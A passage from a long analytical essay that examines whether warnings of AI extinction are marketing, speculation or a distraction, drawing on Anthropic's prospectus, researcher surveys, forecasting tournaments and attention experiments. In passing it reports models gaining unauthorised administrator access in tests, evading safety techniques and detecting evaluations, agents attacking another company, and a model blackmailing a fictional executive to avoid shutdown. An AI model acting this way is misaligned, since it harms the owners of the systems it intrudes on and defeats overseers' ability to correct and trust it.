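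*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic extended Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Later in June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse.

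After that release, the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. The episode counts against the charge that warnings are marketing, because few companies would choose a campaign that gave a government reasons to take their product off the market.

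The British tests settled whether the model could do roughly what its maker said, a question that had stayed open for months with GPT-2. They did not show how much damage an unrestricted release in April would have caused, and they could not show why Anthropic restricted the model. A company would give defenders a two-month head start whether it wanted to protect the public or make its next product seem irresistible. If Fable 5's safeguards hold, the general release is consistent with the original warning, because the danger lay in what people could do with a model that had no safeguards.

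### What investors read, and what they paid

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June, eight weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Critics find the timing suspicious, but it is weak evidence that the warning was marketing, because Anthropic raised money so often that a warning on almost any date would have come within months of a fundraising effort. The company was five years old and had just completed its Series H, its eighth lettered funding round.

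The prospectus itself is better evidence. A prospectus describes a company's business to possible shareholders, and American law lets shareholders sue if it misstates or omits something important. Shortly before Reuters saw the draft, a writer at The State of AI remarked that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign what it said.

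Anthropic published the final version on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

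These numbers impressed reporters more than they should have. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gave word counts for the risk disclosures of several technology companies. Anthropic used about 69,800 words and Meta had used 15,600. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, even though it had no apocalyptic risks to describe.

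The law also punishes companies more readily for omitting a risk than for including a remote one. Listing a remote danger protects a company if the danger arrives and does it little harm otherwise, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk. The sentence about existential risk gives no probability. It shows that Anthropic was willing to repeat its warning in a legal document, but it doesn't show that the directors think extinction is likely.

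The specific admissions are more informative because they make the product look worse. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. The company said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A cynic can still read these admissions as boasts about the models' abilities, but customers and insurers will also see a supplier that cannot fully check its products.

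The prospectus also contains a sales pitch, and safety is part of it. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". The company therefore uses AI's dangers as a reason to invest, whether or not its founders believe those dangers are real.

The warnings did not deter investors. Big Technology had argued in September that they could lead to pauses in data-centre construction and hurt the share sales, and that if they were a marketing attempt, they were "a massive failure". In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17 per cent on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called the offering the biggest in history. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about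 $1.9 billion at that price.

The warnings did not ruin the sale, but possible buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value suggest that other things mattered more. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that in early October, a few weeks after the alarm, some put a fair value at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to about $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Revenue in the first half of the year had risen by 1,300 per cent, which was reason enough to want the shares even without the warnings.

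Advertisements aimed at the public are also fairly cheerful. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. If companies thought that fear of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably have used it in these commercials. Serazio can answer that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it, but the charge is then no longer about motives, and nothing a speaker does could count against it.

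### Rules that shut out rivals

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal drew accusations of regulatory capture, a charge that draws on an older economic theory. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. A large company that frightened legislators into requiring an expensive licence would eliminate smaller competitors with public support.

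In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Clark of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), the journalist who reported this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. He had spent many years judging corporate claims, and he thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

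Readers can check the charge against the law Anthropic supported instead of relying on Albergotti's judgment of sincerity. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Amodei pointed out that it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. A law that burdens Anthropic and spares start-ups is a poor way to shut start-ups out. It could still help do so indirectly, for instance if later laws copied it with a lower threshold, but Sacks would need to show that Anthropic wanted this.

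The accusation is stronger on computer chips and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) notes that Amodei has lobbied for years to limit exports of advanced chips to China and has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, which compete directly with Anthropic's closed ones. Anthropic would therefore gain from export limits even if nobody were in danger. But many people in national security who own no shares in Anthropic also support the limits.

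Other critics accuse the companies of nearly the opposite, warning about doom while fighting any rule that would bind them. There is decent evidence for this too. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure SB 53's supporters with legal threats. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes state AI laws. Large companies also lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024.

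Critics often conflate two different strategies, warning about a danger to get rules and warning about it while blocking rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently enough that a charge against "the industry" is probably wrong about one of them. A company can also support a mild law to prevent a strict one, and neither version of the accusation describes that very well.

If Anthropic hoped its warnings would win over regulators, it has done badly. TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus told investors officials might single it out because of its positions on AI safety. The prospectus listed investigations, uneven enforcement and worse treatment in public contracts and visa decisions. The government had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, although that dispute began when the company refused to let the military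 use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The warnings may still have been an attempt to win regulators over, but Anthropic's executives kept giving them even though they could see by late 2025 that the warnings were hurting the company in Washington.

### The same charge from left and right

Sacks and Wilcox want fewer rules for AI, and if the danger is invented, the government can leave AI alone. Wilcox, writing for the conservative outlet The Blaze, sees the warnings as a way to rig the market against American start-ups, and he calls effective altruism a "bizarre, left-wing ideology".

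Critics on the left distrust the companies for their wealth and power. Marx doubts that the people who sell AI are "the most trustworthy narrators of where the technology is heading". Many who share his view want stricter rules on how the companies already treat workers and the public, and think talk of superintelligence makes the companies look more powerful than they are. A legislator could accept the charge of marketing from both sides and still not know whether to regulate more or less.

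Some people who fear extinction from AI make a different version of the charge. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are truly worried. But he accuses the company of "tractability washing", by which he means that it makes alignment look like a problem a careful company can solve, and so makes it acceptable for anyone to build AI. In his view, the company advertises itself through this reassurance rather than through its warnings. The founders' letter to shareholders fits that description fairly well.

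### What the speakers did

The easiest test of whether a warning is sincere is whether the speaker said the same thing when there was nothing to gain. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good published the core of the argument in the 1960s and had no AI company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as lead author, came out in 2016, when he worked at Google. These dates rule out the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell their products, though a cynic can still say that they later used it for that purpose.

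The individual researchers mostly pass this test. Big Technology points out that speaking against AI companies can lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon, whose warning had looked spontaneous. But Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, which meant giving them up, and the company went public in November. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks endorsed the warning while they still worked at Anthropic, which can hurt a career at least as easily as help it.

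The companies' conduct is more mixed. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models in August to strengthen its safeguards, and it shelved a release in September. Both decisions slowed the company in a close race. But they came after its agents had attacked another company, and fear of lawsuits or regulators would have been reason enough. The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI took present dangers seriously and weaker evidence that its leaders expect a catastrophe.

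Anthropic has said about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even if safety research needs fewer chips than other research.

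Anthropic's research institute said in June that the world should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, according to The New Indian Express article *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus*. The company argued that a pause by one firm would only let its competitors move ahead. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion for a company that wants to warn about AI and keep building it, because it never requires Anthropic to stop first.

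### When motive matters

Even if a chief executive warns of extinction only to raise money, that motive is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A smoke alarm seller also has a financial reason to talk about fires, but houses do burn down, and a customer can't judge the wiring in their home from the seller's income.

A speaker's motive matters when the warning is the only evidence. A warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false. Suppose that a company would call its new model dangerous in 90 per cent of cases where the model is dangerous, and in 80 per cent of cases where it isn't, because the publicity is good either way. A reader who thought the model was 50 per cent likely to be dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 53 per cent after hearing the warning. If an independent tester would call the model dangerous in 90 per cent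 of the dangerous cases and only 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the tester's warning should raise the same reader's estimate to 90 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why Olson was right to be wary in April and why the British tests mattered so much.

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A reader who distrusts Anthropic therefore has reason to ignore what it says about Mythos Preview and look for another source, but not to conclude that the model is harmless. Wilcox cites Claude Opus 4's blackmail test as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although the public knows about that test only because Anthropic published it.

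When outsiders test a model, people can judge the test instead of having to trust the company. The most important limit is that companies decide who gets access and when. Anthropic reportedly refused to give the British institute early access in September, which is one reason to watch whether Amodei keeps his promise of outside evaluators. Anthropic also told investors that its models may detect when someone is evaluating them, so a model may behave well for a government's testers, as for the company's own, only because it is being tested. Nobody can test a superintelligence, because none exists. Any company, honest or not, can offer only arguments for the claim that one would escape control, and people can check those arguments without knowing who makes them or what they sell.

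## The charge that the scenarios are speculation

Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the American research organisation RAND, thinks everyone who predicts extinction by AI is guessing, including those with nothing to sell. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that people present such predictions as experts' numerical forecasts when "they're better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

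Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk from AI. People who warn about that risk rely on scenarios instead. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most of these scenarios pile one assumption on another. Many of the assumptions are about a machine that doesn't exist, and giving the whole scenario a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

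### What would justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case most carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology that they republished with a new preface in 2026. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

1. Count similar events in the past. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.
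2. Calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can partly do this for asteroid impacts, because an asteroid obeys known physical laws. Nobody has such a theory for how AI will develop or how governments will respond.
3. Rely on the forecaster's own judgement. This is worth something if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

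Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these numbers to justify policies, such as restrictions on releasing open models, when officials cannot explain the numbers to the people those policies would burden. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they do not claim that the risk is zero.

Their longer 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", argues instead that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly, and that people can stay in control throughout. This too is a forecast that depends on a choice of past cases. Electricity is a good comparison if AI remains a tool, but the people who fear AI deny that it will.

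### What a p(doom) is

A p(doom) expresses how strongly one person believes that AI will end in disaster. This is a legitimate use of probability, and people reason the same way when they bet on a horse. But nobody has calculated the figure from data, and two well-informed people can give very different figures without either making an arithmetic error.

Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" on *Newsnight*, then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

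The figures people quote also differ in what they estimate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no date in the interview that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still think the overall risk is low.

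In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Many people could survive either outcome. These four men were answering different questions, so a newspaper ranking of their percentages doesn't compare estimates of the same risk.

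### What AI researchers say in surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, during the alarm over AI, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

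The best-known question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers' median answer was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent because some gave much higher figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

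*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023. The median then doubled, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group moving from 5 to 10 per cent can double the median. It would therefore be a poor summary to say that researchers' fear of extinction doubled in a year.

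Small changes in wording can make a large difference. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by people failing to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because the first question covers every case in the second. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, called the result weird and suggested that it arose because different people had answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent.

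In the latest survey, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Quoting only the 2042 date leaves out the less dramatic answer.

The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate how worried researchers are. But the survey probably also includes too few people from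 the leading AI companies, which publish less in academic venues than they used to, and some of those people are very worried.

These surveys show that people who publish AI research commonly think extinction is possible, though not how likely it is. Most of these people have no AI company to promote. The results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50 per cent to a similar question before the event began.

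*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models. Their median estimate of the risk was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. The models' training data probably included a great deal about such surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### One result in four headlines

An editor could turn the September 2026 result into any of these invented headlines.

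| Possible headline | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| "AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, scientists find" | No. The scientists gave opinions and found nothing out, and the question included outcomes in which people survive |
| "Experts put risk of human extinction at 18%" | No. The mean hides how widely the answers vary, and the typical answer was 10 per cent |
| "Half of AI researchers dismiss extinction fears" | No. About half gave less than 10 per cent, but 5 per cent is hardly a dismissal |
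| "Half of AI researchers in survey see at least a 10% risk of extinction or lasting loss of human power" | Yes, if the article gives the response rate and the date |

Headlines often omit a forecast's probability, and coverage sometimes changes its timeframe. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* leaves out that researchers gave this only a 50% chance. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Evan Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade". Even Shendruk (2026), who warns readers about the number in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed the timeframe to 2030.

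The word "catastrophic" can mislead as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought that if current practice continued, 18 of them had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study's definition of "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

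### What trained forecasters say

Experts on a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, predict political and economic events unusually well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and a group of specialists estimated the risk of global disasters and tried to persuade one another.

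The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent, and the chance of an AI disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1 per cent. The Irish Times quotes both figures. AI specialists in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

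The Irish Times also mentions a 2023 panel of nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses, and in her book *Prophecy* she concludes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about the probability.

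In a later study, the institute asked forecasters who were concerned about AI to debate with sceptical ones, and neither group moved much towards the other. They were about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harm could come and how bad it could get.

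Tetlock is now involved in a project that uses AI systems to make forecasts. According to Harford, the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. They also make forecasts about much smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths. People will be able to check those forecasts, and the results may indicate how reliable the forecasts about larger losses are.

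### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

According to Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus complains that most people in the AI industry who predict doom know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to start. An engineer who trains language models has no special knowledge of epidemics. RAND does have people who study weapons and disease, and its 2025 report by Vermeer and his colleagues, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined three possible means of extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

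RAND researchers found that AI could cause human extinction but that it would be extremely difficult. Pandemics were a bigger threat than the other two threats they considered, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. People are numerous and live almost everywhere, and a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave about 800,000 alive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that AI could still do enormous damage if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

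*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It argued that once people have lost control, an AI system would not need a single weapon that kills everyone, because it could order some people to kill others and would have billions of years to kill those who remained.

RAND's report is a good answer to the claim that one engineered virus would end humanity. It is less relevant to a superintelligence that has already taken control, because survivors could not rebuild if it kept interfering. But that objection assumes people have permanently lost control, which is the part of the core argument with the least evidence. Vermeer's team concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out", which is also partly a judgement, because nobody can test how a machine cleverer than its opponents would carry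 it out.

### Hidden assumptions in 81 papers

The problem persists in academic publishing. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 publications and kept the 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper to identify what its writers took for granted.

Many papers treated success at games and tests as a measure of general intelligence. Many also assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, without explaining how. Papers often moved from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, without defining the term. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that hardware and the supply of new ideas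 would limit runaway self-improvement.

Probabilities were very common. One paper suggested that language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Another gave a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years and assumed that such AI would be an existential danger as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make their authors seem objective and turn them into "experts".

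The review's criticisms are damaging to the weaker papers. The core argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious, but the neglect of chips and money does affect it, because the argument says AI systems could improve rapidly. The review acknowledges that its databases miss some views, and much of the debate takes place in books and on forums. Its search also predates most of the recent experiments on misbehaving models. The review accepts that nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, yet it concludes that policymakers need not give them priority, which itself requires an estimate of how likely they are.

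The sceptical case is no better developed in academic journals. Newspapers often print it, but Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that sets it out systematically.

### Deciding, testing and grading

Governments cannot wait for a reliable probability before they decide what to do. A minister who refuses to fund safety research because the risk is unknown has acted as if it were small. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, multiplied by eight billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths. But a large enough disaster makes any guess above zero look urgent, so this sort of calculation can justify almost anything. It could make preparing for an alien invasion look urgent, yet Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about one.

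It is more useful to ask which measures would make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Letting outside evaluators test new models is worthwhile even if extinction is very unlikely, while stopping AI development for decades makes sense only to someone who thinks the risk is high. People can also hold a view on policy without agreeing on a risk estimate. In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

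Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that analysis is possible even without past cases. Researchers can test components of the argument, and forecasters can state which observations would change their minds. He also warns against just multiplying guessed probabilities for each step, because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, if AI turns out to be good at deceiving people, it is more likely both to resist correction and to succeed.

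*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested one step in these scenarios, the claim that AI could soon do the work of improving AI. The researchers gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Twelve members of the research team predicted the results beforehand. Seven gave the agents at most a 30 per cent chance of producing a paper good enough to pass, and seven expected creativity and judgement to be the main weakness. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases prove little, but anyone can repeat the test with a newer model.

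*AI 2027* attaches dates to its story, which makes it easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted speed. This is a respectable result and an honest way to treat a forecast. However, it covers only the early part of the story, and being roughly right about how fast AI improves does not show that the ending is right.

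### Who has been wrong before

AI enthusiasts have often predicted advances far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it had not arrived by March 2023. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

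Recently, experts have more often predicted AI advances too late than too early. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061; in the latest survey, that date was 2042. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that the median expert on its current panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

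The superforecasters' low figure deserves somewhat less confidence than their reputation suggests, because a forecaster who expects slow progress has an extra reason to think that disaster is far off. Still, underestimating what AI can do doesn't necessarily mean underestimating its danger. The early failures are also a reason to be cautious about forecasts that name a year.

### What people have seen and what they infer

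The charge of speculation applies to some steps of the core argument more than others.

| Step | What people have observed | What they still infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability in nearly every field | AI agents can carry out the engineering in a research project, but in two tests they did not produce an acceptable paper | AI will improve itself without human help and become a superintelligence |
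| Its aims differ from its developers' | Facebook's bots learned to feign interest, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions | Such faults will survive in far more capable systems and become lasting goals |
| It resists correction | Models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid a shutdown in a contrived test | Systems will resist in ordinary use, or hide their aims until they are strong enough |
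| People cannot regain control | Nothing comparable: OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they were doing | A superintelligence would defeat every attempt to stop it, and people would die out |

Reporters overlook the middle column when they call the whole argument speculation, and the right-hand column when they treat the July attack as a preview of extinction. The evidence is thinnest for permanent loss of control, where Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions is strongest. But waiting to observe that step would not be safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on.

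## The charge that warnings distract from present harms

A person can accept that AI might one day escape human control and still object to how much people talk about it. The objection is that this talk takes attention from people who need it now, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program. The argument has four premises.

1. The public, the press and governments have limited attention.
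2. Warnings about extinction take a large share of the attention that AI gets.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.
4. That is the wrong priority.

Few dispute that attention is limited. Researchers can check where it goes by counting articles, laws and grants, or by asking people what worries them. Whether catastrophic risks get too much of it is partly a value judgement, but it also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the danger a "ghost story". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that resources should go elsewhere if she is right, but that silencing the warnings would be a serious mistake if she is wrong.

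### Who makes the charge

Critics made the charge before ChatGPT existed. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one expert said that superintelligence is very easy to talk about because books on it contain such wonderful stories, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

The charge became common after the open letters of 2023. Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that regulators need research into real harms, "not glorified press releases about existential risks". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained in *Science* in 2024 that the subject "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, makes a milder version of the charge. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously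 but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models already need rules.

Five ethicists develop the charge at length in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), published in a medical ethics journal. They compare the warnings to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head and the hare starts a stampede by announcing the end of the earth. They argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight, which draws attention away from present harms. For example, GPT-4 has suggested different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender, and an American court has fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They add that the warnings distract from nuclear weapons, drug-resistant infections and AI's benefits, such as its help in finding new antibiotics.

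Nancy Jecker said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will refuse them a job or a bank loan. This is a good reason to include other people in the debate, however large the present and future dangers are.

Jecker and colleagues want a "wide-angle lens" that takes in both extinction and present harms. But they offer little evidence that attention has moved from present harms to extinction. They cite a 2023 poll by Nature in which most of 1,600 scientists worried about near-term problems, such as AI tools entrenching bias or making fraud easier. The poll was about AI in research, so it is not much evidence of scientists' views on extinction, but it gives no sign that the warnings that year had made them forget present problems.

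### What the headlines did to people's worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They report the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

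Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The questions varied between studies and covered how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

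The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look statistically significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each result is still significant after a correction for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
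| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but only just |
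| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their concern about present harms should have fallen instead. A reader who has just learned that AI might be powerful enough to kill everyone may also find it easier to believe that AI can spread lies or take jobs.

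In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. On average, therefore, the warnings had not reversed any group's priorities, even right after people read them.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that fits the charge, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger June study did not replicate it. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June study cannot rule out a real effect in Britain. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present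 ones, which fits these results better than the paper's slightly more confident title.

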